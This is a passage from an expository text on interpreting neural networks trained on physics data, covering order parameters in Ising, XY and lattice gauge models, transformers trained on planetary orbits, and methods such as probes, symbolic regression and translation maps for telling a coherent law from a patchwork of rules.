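A phase, such as magnetised or unmagnetised iron, is a form of matter with its own large-scale properties. An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in another. The standard example is the magnetisation, or average spin, in the Ising model, a grid of spins that are each +1 or −1. The model's energy is minus the sum of the products s₁s₂ of neighbouring spins, so neighbours that agree lower the energy. In the cold phase most spins agree, and in the hot phase they are disordered. On an infinite square grid, the phase changes at a temperature of 2/ln(1 + √2), about 2.27, in units where the interaction has strength 1.

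In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) simulated this model at many temperatures, labelled each snapshot "low" or "high", and trained a network with 100 hidden units on the raw spins. It classified 94 per cent of new snapshots correctly on a 10 by 10 grid and up to 99 per cent on a 40 by 40 grid.

To find out how, they built a network by hand with only three hidden units, each of which compares the magnetization with a threshold. This network classified the snapshots very accurately. They then trained a three-unit network from random weights, and the input to each unit became nearly a linear function of the magnetization. This is good evidence about the small network, but only indirect evidence about the one with 100 units.

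The large network also worked on a triangular grid, which it had not been trained on. It estimated the transition temperature as 3.636, and the exact value is 3.641. But the handmade network gave 3.634, so a magnetization threshold is enough to get this result.

### Shrinking what the network can see

Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, found a way to extract a formula from a trained network. Their design applies the same small network to every patch of the grid, averages the results, and turns the average into a prediction. They shrank the patch until performance dropped, using 28 by 28 grids at temperatures well away from the transition.

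| Patch | Loss on new snapshots |
|---|---|
| 28 × 28 (whole grid) | 0.023 |
| 1 × 2 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.189 |
| None (guessing) | 0.693 |

Because s² = 1, any function of a single spin s has the form a + bs. A network with a patch of one spin averages such a function over the grid, so its output can depend only on the magnetization. A plot showed that it depended on the magnetization's absolute value. With a patch of two neighbouring spins, the only new term is s₁s₂, whose average is the energy per spin up to sign and scale. The output of the 1 × 2 network closely followed this average, not the magnetization.

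The two networks had the same task but used different quantities because their patch sizes differed. The energy also worked better than the order parameter. One likely reason is that a cold grid can get stuck with half its spins up and half down. On a 28 by 28 grid whose opposite edges join, such a state has no magnetization, but its energy per spin is −1.86, close to the minimum of −2.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional interpretations, which describe what a network computes overall, from mechanistic ones, which explain the operations inside it. Shrinking the patch gives a functional interpretation.

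### A magnet in disguise

A network can easily find the relevant quantities in an ordinary magnet, because it only has to add up the spins or compare neighbours. Morishita and Todo (2021), in *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, made the task harder by giving every site of a 64 by 64 grid a hidden random sign and multiplying each spin by its site's sign. If four spins all point up and the hidden signs are +, −, −, +, the data show +, −, −, +. The ordinary magnetization of these four spins is now zero. The correct order parameter multiplies each spin by its hidden sign before averaging.

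The networks had to assign each snapshot to one of nine temperatures, eight of them in the hot phase. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

| Network | Ordinary magnet | Disguised magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Convolutional | 95.7% | 94.2% |

A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid. Here it computed the energy, which changes steadily with temperature. The fully connected network computed the magnetization, which is close to zero at all the hot temperatures and so barely distinguishes them. On the disguised magnet, each network found the disguised version of the same quantity.

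Morishita and Todo could also recover the hidden signs from the weights. In the fully connected network, the pattern of positive and negative weights matched the hidden signs. They trained 1,000 networks of each type with different hidden signs, and recovered every sign correctly from more than 75 per cent of the fully connected networks and more than 90 per cent of the convolutional ones. The signs can be recovered only up to flipping all of them, which changes nothing physical. This is an unfamiliar encoding with a known translation map. A probe for the ordinary magnetization would have missed it, even though the network had learned the right physics.

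The disguise has to be the same for every snapshot. When half the snapshots had one disguise and half had another, the networks relied on the parts of the grid where the two agreed, and accuracy fell to 18.6 and 89.4 per cent. If each snapshot had a new disguise, the spins would be pure noise and the networks could learn nothing from them.

### Vortices that the network did not need

In the XY model, each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane. On an infinite two-dimensional grid, the magnetization is zero at every temperature above absolute zero. The model still has a transition, at a temperature of about 0.893, which involves vortices. Suppose the arrows at the corners of a small square point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees as you go round it. Each arrow is turned 90 degrees from the last, including the step from 270 back to 0, so the turns add up to 360 degrees, which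 makes a vortex. Vortices are bound in pairs with partners that wind the other way below the transition temperature, and the pairs separate above it.

In *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition* (2017), Beach, Golubeva and Melko trained a convolutional network on the raw angles, and it classified the two phases accurately. But finite grids have some magnetization, which shrinks very slowly as the grid grows. At the transition it is proportional to L^(−1/8), where L is the width of the grid, so halving it requires a grid 256 times wider. A network can therefore learn a magnetization threshold for its own grid size and ignore the vortices.

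Two results suggest this happened. The network's predicted transition temperature didn't shift with grid size as it should in theory, although it did for networks that received the vortices as input. Beach and colleagues also trained networks on false labels that put the boundary between "low" and "high" in the wrong place. A network given the raw angles of 64 by 64 grids could learn any false boundary below the true transition with more than 98.5 per cent accuracy. That is easy if the network uses magnetization, which changes steadily with temperature, but much harder if it uses vortices, which are rare at all low temperatures.

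They then designed a network whose early layers could compute vortices by taking the differences between neighbouring angles, wrapping them into the range from −180 to 180 degrees, and adding them up. They tried three versions:

- With the vortex calculation fixed in place, the network did worse than the others on grids narrower than 16 and best on grids wider than 32, or about 1,000 spins.
- When the network started from the vortex calculation but could change it, training destroyed the calculation on small grids and kept it on large ones.
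- When the network started from random weights, it never found vortices at any size.

The textbook explanation was a worse classifier than the proxy on small grids. On large grids it was better, but networks didn't learn it through ordinary training.

An accurate transition temperature is also weak evidence that a network has learned a model's physics, because the network only has to respond to something that changes at the transition. *A Machine Learning study of the two-dimensional antiferromagnetic Ising model* (2025) describes a network that located the transition accurately after training on just two kinds of artificial pattern, with no data from the model under study.

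### Formulas from experimental data

*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter from experimental quantum simulator* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) extended the patch method to measurements on real atoms. Its network has parallel branches that take patches of different shapes as input. A penalty that increases with patch size shuts down branches that the task doesn't require. The average over the grid of any function a branch learns is a weighted sum of correlators, which are averaged products of spins in a fixed pattern. This generalises the argument from s² = 1.

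One experiment used an 8 by 8 array of atoms whose spins were nearly all aligned at the start and formed a checkerboard pattern by the end. Five automatic methods all put the main change at 1.1 microseconds. Cybiński and colleagues trained a network to tell earlier snapshots from later ones, and it did so with 99.14 per cent accuracy. Only the network's single-spin branch remained, and it simply compared the average spin with 0.387. The network had therefore detected the loss of the initial alignment. The checkerboard forms later, at roughly 3 microseconds according to calculations for similar arrays. A reader who saw only the accuracy might have assumed that the network had detected the checkerboard transition.

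The other experiment was a version of the XY model on a 6 by 7 array, with spins measured along two axes, X and Z. The established order parameter is closely related to the square of the average X spin. The network's formula included this square but relied more on two Z correlators, one for adjacent atoms and one for diagonal neighbours. Networks trained only on X measurements reached 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for Z alone and 94 per cent for both. Physicists don't regard either Z correlator as an order parameter, but in a single snapshot the correlators indicate the phase more reliably than the square of the average X spin does.

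Cybiński and colleagues also found that many different combinations of branches gave almost the same accuracy. The penalty selects a simple combination, so the resulting formula is one of several that perform the task well.

The quantity a network represents best can also change during training. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) follows an autoencoder as it trains on Ising snapshots. After about 1,000 training steps, the snapshots it reconstructed had almost exactly the right magnetization. By 10,000 steps their magnetization was less accurate, because the network was learning the smaller-scale patterns that determine the energy.

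### Relabelling a lattice

Lattice gauge theories, which physicists use to simulate the forces inside atomic nuclei, assign variables to the links between neighbouring sites. Gauge freedom here means one can choose a sign for every site and multiply each link's variable by the signs at its two ends without changing anything measurable. The choice of signs can differ between snapshots.

Take one small square, called a plaquette, with corners A, B, C and D, and flip the sign at A:

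| | AB | BC | CD | DA | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | ½ | −1 |
| After | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −½ | −1 |

The average link changes, so it can't be a physical quantity. The product around the square stays the same because A belongs to two of its links, and the two changes of sign cancel. The same is true of any closed loop, since a loop that enters a site also leaves it. The product along an open path changes if the sign at one end flips. For example, the product from A through B to C goes from −1 to +1.

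A product of links around a closed loop is called a Wilson loop. If the opposite edges of the lattice join, a loop can run straight across the lattice and return to its start. A loop that does this in the time direction is called a Polyakov loop. In more realistic theories, the links are matrices. The relabelling at the starting point then remains after those at the other points on the loop still cancel, and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) removes it.

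### Local loops and a loop through time

Carrasquilla and Melko tested the simplest theory of this kind, in which the energy is minus the sum of the plaquette products. At zero temperature every product is +1. No average of single spins can serve as an order parameter. Physicists are interested in the zero-temperature state for its topological order, which concerns closed loops that extend across the whole lattice.

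Their fully connected network did no better than guessing. A convolutional network with 2 by 2 filters distinguished zero-temperature snapshots from infinite-temperature ones with 100 per cent accuracy. To see which feature it used, they altered the cold snapshots in two ways. Flipping a regular pattern of spins breaks many plaquettes but preserves the topological order, and the network classified most of these altered snapshots as hot. Cutting snapshots into quarters and stitching together pieces from different ones disrupts the long loops but breaks plaquettes only along the seams, and the network classified these as cold with high confidence. It was therefore using the plaquettes and not the topology.

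They also built a network by hand that classifies a snapshot as cold only if every plaquette is intact. It too scored 100 per cent on the original test, so that test couldn't distinguish its rule from the trained network's. But the hand-built network would reject a stitched snapshot with even one broken plaquette. The trained network was more tolerant, so its rule probably depended on how many plaquettes were broken.

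Wetzel and Scherzer applied their patch method to SU(2) gauge theory, a simplified theory of the force that binds quarks. Quarks are confined in one phase and free in the other. The lattice had two sites in the time direction and eight in each direction of space. Each link between neighbouring sites is a 2 by 2 matrix described by four numbers, a, b, c and d, whose squares add up to 1. A patch of one site was useless, but two sites, one after the other in time, were enough to classify the phases almost perfectly.

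They fitted a polynomial with 561 terms to the output of a network trained on these patches. Four terms had coefficients of about 7.4, −7.2, −7.3 and −7.5, while the next largest that they print is about 0.3. Rounded and rescaled, the result is

a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁,

where 0 and 1 label the two time links. This is half the trace of their product, so the network had found the Polyakov loop, the textbook order parameter.

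However, the network learned a version that works only on a biased sample. In the free phase, the average Polyakov loop is equally likely to be positive or negative, so physicists use its absolute value. Wetzel and Scherzer started every simulation with all links equal to the identity matrix, which favours positive values, and their network's output depends on the sign of the loop. Multiplying all the time links in one time slice by −1 reverses that sign but leaves the energy and the phase the same. According to their formula, the network would then label a free snapshot as confined.

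### Testing and building in invariance

Gauge invariance can be used to test whether a network relies on physical features, without anyone having to identify what it has learned. The experimenter applies a gauge transformation to an input, runs the network again and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the network is using something that isn't physical. The experimenter needs to know the symmetry but not the order parameter. A network that always gives the same answer also passes, so its accuracy has to be checked as well.

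In *Lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks*, Favoni, Ipp and colleagues (2020) ran this test on ordinary convolutional networks that predict Wilson loops in SU(2) theory. The networks had learned to be approximately invariant. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging relabellings instead of choosing them at random, some changed the predictions drastically, so testing only random relabellings can miss large failures.

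Favoni and colleagues also designed a network, the L-CNN, that is invariant whatever its weights. It starts with the plaquettes at each site and builds larger loops from them using two operations. One takes a loop at a neighbouring site and adds the connecting link, out and back, so that the loop starts at the current site. The other multiplies loops that start at the same site. Each round of these operations can double the enclosed area, so a 4 by 4 loop needs four rounds. A final trace makes the output invariant. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) sketches the proof that such layers can build a loop of any size by adding one plaquette at a time.

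The researchers trained 2,680 ordinary networks for comparison. On two-dimensional lattices, these networks did well only on single plaquettes, which most of them received as input. For 4 by 4 loops, the best one always predicted the average of the training data. The L-CNNs were accurate for every loop size and also worked on lattices much larger than the 8 by 8 ones used in training.

An L-CNN passes the relabelling test even before training, just as a Hamiltonian network conserves its learned H even when H is wrong. We can therefore tell whether an L-CNN has learned anything only from its accuracy.

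When invariance is built into a network, physicists may not need to interpret the function it learns. To calculate the energy of a pair of fixed quarks, they use Wilson loops with two sides in space and two in time. *Wilson loops with neural networks* (2026) describes a network that replaces the straight sides in space with a learned combination of many paths between the same endpoints. *Neural network interpolators for Wilson loops* (2026) uses the same approach, with every layer respecting the gauge symmetry. The sides in time stay fixed, so the possible energies are the same for any weights. Training affects only how strongly the loop picks out the lowest energy, so physicists can measure that energy without knowing what the combination of paths means.

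## How can one coherent law be told from a patchwork of rules?

A pendulum obeys a = −sin x, but one could predict its motion without that law, using a table of the sine at every tenth of a radian from −π to π, with straight lines joining neighbouring values. This gives about 63 separate rules, each for its own narrow range of angles, and their error never exceeds 0.00125. A simulated swing would look almost the same with the table as with the law. But if the pendulum goes over the top and reaches an angle of 7 radians, the table has no entry, while the law still applies.

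A researcher who opens up a network and finds no forces could be looking at a table like this or at a correct law in an unfamiliar encoding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that a network built from ReLUs always computes straight pieces joined together, so finding such pieces doesn't tell us which it is. That depends on whether something unifies the pieces. Freeborn uses the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between a unified hypothesis, in which evidence for one part supports the others, and a "monstrous" one, in which each part is supported only by its own data. Suppose a pendulum accelerates 2 per cent faster than expected at 0.1 radians. If the law has an adjustable strength of gravity, we should now expect 2 per cent more at 3 radians too, whereas in the table only the entries near 0.1 change.

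### A transformer trained on orbits

In the best-known test of this kind, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The data contained 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts. Each coordinate went into one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. Half the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months.

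The transformer predicted planets' next positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that assuming no movement would already score about 0.998, based on the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. But even a hundred steps ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming no movement.

Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what the transformer had learned besides prediction. They fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further, on a small new dataset whose answers depend only on the state. They then test how the network extrapolates to other inputs, and repeat this with many datasets. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method doesn't read anything from the activations.

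One of their simpler examples is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences. There are then two things to check:

- *Respecting states*: the network should give R and RRL the same answer, because they lead to the same position.
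- *Distinguishing states*: over many random labellings, the network should often give R and RR different answers, because they lead to different positions.

A network that always outputs 1 passes the first check perfectly and fails the second, while a network that treats every sequence as a separate case does the opposite. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on the walker's moves scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An older type of recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

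The inductive bias probe depends only on which inputs share a state, so a network could number the positions backwards, or store them as angles, and still pass. Vafa and colleagues give the example of the board game Othello, where a linear probe's success depends on whether one describes the discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs". The same boards are equal under both descriptions, so the inductive bias probe gives the same score for either.

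That guarantee holds for systems with a finite list of states. Orbits form a continuous range, so the probe also needs a standard for which states are similar, and that standard depends on the choice of variables. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with answers that were linear functions of a planet's position, its velocity and the masses. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received those quantities directly. The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. But a network that stored the same state as the size and shape of an orbit would have to learn a nonlinear function from 100 examples, while the oracle had to learn a linear one, so the network could do badly even if it had all the information about the state.

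### The force test

Vafa and colleagues' second test asked for a specifically Newtonian quantity. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. In our own solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as training data, the predicted force vectors were poor.

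Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on its predictions for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got a different formula for each. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

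The details of the experiment don't support the conclusion that the five formulas are five different laws. According to the paper's appendix, each "galaxy" was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The differences between the formulas must therefore come from the draw and the search. Some of the formulas also have almost no content. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulations, it never exceeds 0.001, and cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is constant to within a few parts in a million. The five formulas do show that the predictions followed no short law that the search could find.

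### Is a planet's mass visible in its orbit?

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its motion doesn't. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the acceleration,

a = Gm₂/r²,

from which m₁ has disappeared. A planet of a millionth of a solar mass and one of a ten-thousandth can follow the same orbit, although the force on the second is 100 times as strong. Astronomers can weigh real planets because planets pull on their stars, their moons and each other. Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets and computed each orbit separately from Kepler's equation, so the training data contained no trace of a planet's mass. No network could have learned it. The star's mass, by contrast, follows from the size of the orbit and its period.

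Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. They scaled the force vectors so that the largest in each orbit had length 1, which removes the effect of mass, so mass can't explain the poor force vectors predicted for our solar system. For the test on force sizes, they revealed two true forces from every test orbit. If the force is F₀ at distance r₀, it is F₀r₀²/r² at any other distance, so one value is enough in principle to calculate the rest. But F₀r₀² isn't in the orbit that the transformer reads, so fine-tuning has to store it in the weights separately for each of 1,000 orbits. The oracle received the planet's mass with every input, so its success is a poor standard of comparison.

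In a more convincing experiment in the appendix, Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, both orbiting their shared centre of mass. Both masses can be inferred from this motion, because the relative sizes of the two orbits give the ratio of the masses and the period gives their sum. The transformer still failed, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁e^(−r). One version of the test is flawed because one mass can't be inferred from the motion, but that doesn't explain why the transformer failed every version.

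### Did fine-tuning erase the answer?

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of getting forces out of the transformer, testing both on systems unlike those in its training data. Forces from a linear probe on the frozen network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network itself had done much of the conversion from positions to forces.

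Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the most heavily altered units, while mass was as readable as before. They suggest this happened because the fine-tuning data was too narrow, since every star in it had the same mass.

The results of Internò and colleagues show that failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a network lacked the relevant information. They are weaker evidence that the transformer had learned Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave 0.1/r² plus a nested sine function, and in the simplest formula it produced, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gravity grows with distance. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues on force vectors, so their fine-tuning may have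 damaged the network more than the original experiment did. Vafa and colleagues could also reply that a network may not rely on a quantity that a probe can read from it. The two findings are compatible, since the transformer contained much of the information about force, but not in a form that fine-tuning built on.

### Forces or ellipses

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause at an earlier step, in the bins. A transformer starts with no information about which bins are neighbours and has to learn this from data. In the published network, a linear probe recovered a bin's position with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps.

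The bins are also coarse compared with the effect of gravity. In one week, the Sun's pull moves the Earth about 0.0145 AU from where it would be if it had repeated the previous week's step. That is the width of a single bin, and the shift is far smaller for the outer planets. A network can therefore infer very little about the force from three successive weekly positions and has to combine many of them.

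Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly over long predictions, so they added random noise to the earlier positions during training to make the networks less sensitive to imperfect inputs. To simplify the physics, they fixed the star in place and gave it the same mass in every orbit (GM = 1). They varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use, and trained linear probes for two sets of quantities.

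| Context length | R² for force | R² for orbit parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The orbit parameters were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the star. The vector is longer for more elongated orbits. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. They think the Keplerian network is a curve-fitter that has in effect memorised its training distribution, and that only the Newtonian network has learned the mechanism.

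Two positions were enough only because the star's mass never changed. They give a position and a velocity, and with the mass fixed, the force depends only on position. When stars have different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls.

### Orbital elements as coordinates

Orbital elements are the numbers that specify an orbit and a body's place on it. For a planet moving in a plane around a fixed star, four are enough if we also know whether it travels clockwise or counterclockwise. One possible set is the semi-major axis a (half the ellipse's long axis), the two components of the eccentricity vector, and the planet's direction as seen from the star. The eccentricity vector points to the closest approach, and its length e measures how elongated the orbit is.

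A planet at x = 1, y = 0 moves in the y direction at a speed of 1.2, with GM = 1. Its energy per unit mass is ½(1.2)² − 1 = −0.28. For an ellipse this equals −1/(2a), so a = 1.786. The eccentricity vector is (0.44, 0). We can also recover the original distance and speed from these values. The planet is at its closest approach, so its distance is a(1 − e) = 1.786 × 0.56 = 1, and the energy then gives a speed of 1.2. Converting the original four numbers into four others therefore loses no information.

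With a fixed star, the "Keplerian" variables are related to position and velocity by an invertible change of coordinates. The law in these coordinates is that three of the numbers stay constant and the fourth advances so that the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This is the same kind of description as the spring's constant r and steadily growing θ. One traditional set of orbital elements, named after the astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay, is also a set of canonical coordinates.

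Freeborn describes a network that fits the word "curve-fitting" better. It was trained on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations to take a date and output the position of Mars in the sky. It draws smooth curves through the recorded points, and nothing in those curves would help predict the position of Venus. Freeborn's second version has an elliptical orbit built in and only has to learn its parameters. From the same observations, it found an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and a period of 687 days. Liu and colleagues' long-context network is more like this second version, except that nobody built in the ellipse.

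Astronomers also use orbital elements when orbits are not perfect ellipses. If another body pulls on the planet, the elements change slowly, and equations describe how. One of them takes two lines to derive. A small extra acceleration f along the direction of motion changes the energy at the rate vf, where v is the speed. Since the energy is −1/2a,

da/dt = 2a²vf.

According to *Implicit gauge symmetry emerging in the N-body problem of celestial mechanics*, Lagrange put the full set of such equations into closed form between 1808 and 1810 by letting the constants of the two-body orbit vary.

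This description has its own gauge freedom. Many ellipses around the star pass through the planet's present position, so the position alone doesn't determine the elements. The usual choice, which *Gauge Freedom in Orbital Mechanics* calls the Lagrange constraint, is the ellipse tangent to the planet's actual path. *Gauge Freedom in the N-body problem of Celestial Mechanics* shows that a different choice changes the equations for the elements but not the planet's trajectory. A probe for the standard elements could therefore score badly on a network that used a different, equally correct set.

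### What would separate the two networks

Since the variables are equivalent, only a difference between the networks' update rules could show that one had learned more than the other. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations outside its training data, but they didn't test this.

Adding a third body is the obvious test, but neither network would pass it as trained. The short-context network has learned the pull of one fixed star, and its input doesn't include the position of any other body. The two networks would probably fail differently. Suppose a passing body briefly pushes the planet in the example, raising its speed from 1.2 to 1.21. The semi-major axis grows from 1.786 to 1.866, and the period from 15.0 to 16.0. A network that uses only the last two positions would be right again as soon as both came from after the push, while one that averages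 over 100 positions would continue to mix the old orbit with the new one.

Even that failure would come from the averaging and not from the ellipses, because a network could recompute the elements from the last two positions and recover just as quickly. Averaging also reduces the effect of errors in the positions. If two positions 0.2 time units apart each have errors of 0.1, the velocity calculated from them is typically wrong by about 0.7 in each direction, when the planet's speed is around 1. Averaging may be why Liu and colleagues' long-context networks predicted more accurately over long stretches.

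A fast comet would be another good test. At a distance of 1, a body moving faster than √2 escapes, and its path is no longer an ellipse. The force is still −1/r², but a grows without limit as the speed approaches √2 and is negative beyond it. A network that stored a would break down at √2, but one that stored 1/a might not, because 1/a passes smoothly through zero.

### One rule across contexts

The orbit experiments suggest four general signs of a coherent law, none of which requires human variables. The first is that a single rule covers every context. One can test this by separating the inputs by a physical property, such as near and far orbits or light and heavy stars, and checking whether a rule fitted to one group predicts the network's behaviour in another. Random samples from one pool, like the five galaxies, can't reveal a change of rule.

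The grading instructions in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) apply a similar standard to language models that investigate simulated worlds. A model's proposed law counts as correct if it makes equivalent predictions across all the allowed interventions, even if it describes the mechanism differently. Matching a few observed outcomes isn't enough. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) finds that large physics networks generalise under some physical conditions and not others, and that averages can hide this difference.

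One law can look like several rules when each region is fitted separately. Let x be a pendulum's angle from the bottom of its swing and a its angular acceleration, in suitable units. Near the bottom, a is approximately −x, so the pendulum accelerates back towards the bottom. Near the top, a is approximately x − π, so it accelerates away from the balance point. These rules look like opposites, but both approximate a = −sin x. Before calling a network a patchwork, one has to check whether a single function accounts for all its local rules.

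A network can also combine a law with shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the example of an Othello network that has an internal model of the board but also uses brittle rules of thumb. An approximate match to a law may explain only part of what such a network does.

### Transfer to new tasks

A law should help with tasks the network wasn't trained on. A network that encodes the state of an orbit should need few examples to learn the planet's speed or its distance from the star, whereas a table of next positions wouldn't help with either. The inductive bias probe is based on this idea.

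The weakness is that fine-tuning can remove knowledge, as in the orbit experiment, or add it. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova. Linear probes on the frozen networks could barely recover the internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but this increase reflects the fine-tuning more than what the networks had learned before.

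Different measures of transfer can also give conflicting results. Vafa and colleagues trained two transformers, one already trained on Othello and one untrained, to say which player had more discs. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. Yet on the inductive bias probe, the two scored about equally at respecting states (0.70 and 0.71), and the first scored lower at distinguishing them (0.62 against 0.84).

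A network can also score poorly because it represents the state more coarsely than the test does. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the Othello board, the networks' wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. The original training had required only legal moves. A network that merges boards with the same legal moves has lost information, but it may still follow one consistent rule.

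### Agreement where contexts overlap

If a network has learned one law, different routes to the same prediction should agree. Vafa and colleagues' transformer learned both weekly and six-monthly steps, so one could compare its predictions of a planet's position 26 weeks ahead using either 26 weekly steps or one six-month step. Predictions from two separate sets of rules need not agree except where both are accurate.

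Inside the training range, both routes may be close to the truth and therefore to each other, whatever produced them. Comparing them is informative only for unusual orbits, where the predictions have started to go wrong. Two routes that make the same error probably share a rule, though the error could also come from a bias in the data. Smooth joins are not evidence of a single law, since the 63 rules in the sine table meet exactly at their boundaries.

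### A short description

The table of sines has 64 numbers, and a table ten times finer needs ten times as many. The formula sin x stays the same length at any accuracy. In Freeborn's account, when a description is much shorter than the data and still predicts well, that is a sign that it has captured a real pattern.

Freeborn shows such a pattern forming in a transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 110 + 5 = 2. The network trained on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but failed on the rest for a long time, as a lookup table would. Then its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. By the end, a small number of regular waves across the grid of sums accounted for most of the network's output. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that a network of this kind turns each number into a rotation and adds by combining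 the rotations. Turning 110/113 of a circle and then another 5/113 leaves you 2/113 past the start. This is an unfamiliar way to add, but it is a single rule that works for every pair of numbers.

However, a formula's length depends on the vocabulary. A symbolic regression limited to r, m₁ and m₂ can miss a rule that is short in orbital elements. A short formula can also stand for a long one, as with x/S_vv in MASS, which needs a new function S for each system. A fair count has to include every function the formula relies on and, if someone has translated the network's variables into familiar ones, the translation map. Otherwise, a complicated enough map could make even a lookup table look like Newton's law.

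## How can an unfamiliar encoding be translated?

To read an unfamiliar encoding, a researcher needs a translation map, which is an explicit function from the network's variables to those of a human formulation. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying a concept that someone already has in mind from discovering an unexpected one. Verification requires a lot of prior knowledge. Discovery can require less, but a search with few restrictions can also find a law in a network that has learned nothing.

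### Names and vocabularies

Probes require the most prior knowledge, because someone has to name a quantity and supply its true values. The Taylor probe requires only slightly less, because it also detects functions of the named quantity.

Symbolic regression can find a formula without being told which law to look for, but researchers must choose the variables and operations it can use and the part of the network to fit. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues applied it to graph networks trained on simulated particles. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message. A second part adds up the messages that reach a particle and turns the total into an acceleration. When the researchers trained the network in a way that favored short messages and fitted formulas to them, they recovered the force laws used in the simulations.

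A linear map is enough to translate the messages because the network adds them. Suppose each message were the cube of a force. Forces of 1 and 12 in the same direction would give a total of 1,729, and so would forces of 9 and 10. The second part of the network would then receive the same number for net forces of 13 and 19. Any other nonlinear function of the force causes the same problem. The messages can therefore stretch, rotate or mix the components of the force, but only linearly.

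Pablo Lemos and colleagues later applied this approach to 30 years of data on the Sun, planets and large moons. They fitted the unknown masses along with the network, then used symbolic regression on the result to recover Newton's law of gravitation. Because they had built in Newton's second and third laws, the network already had a variable for force, which a network that stored orbital elements would lack.

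### Variables that make the equation short

Another approach is to search for variables and an equation together. In 2019 Kathleen Champion and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose latent variables had to obey an equation built from a fixed list of terms, such as z, z² and sin z, with a penalty for using many of them. From simulated pendulum images, it found a variable z whose acceleration was close to −sin z, an equation that is short only because the list included the sine.

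Choosing the shortest equations doesn't single out the variables humans use. All three encodings of a cooling cup of coffee have laws with a single term. For the spring of stiffness 4, position and velocity need two terms, the mixtures u = x + v and w = x − v need four, and the polar variables r and θ need only one. Choosing by length would therefore select the polar variables over the textbook position and velocity.

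### Conserved quantities and hidden symmetries

A search for conserved quantities doesn't need to know what any variable means. Suppose a network stores u and w, and we look for a combination au² + buw + cw² that never changes. The only solutions are multiples of

5u² + 6uw + 5w²,

which is eight times the spring's energy. The search never had to identify the position or the velocity, although it did assume a quadratic formula.

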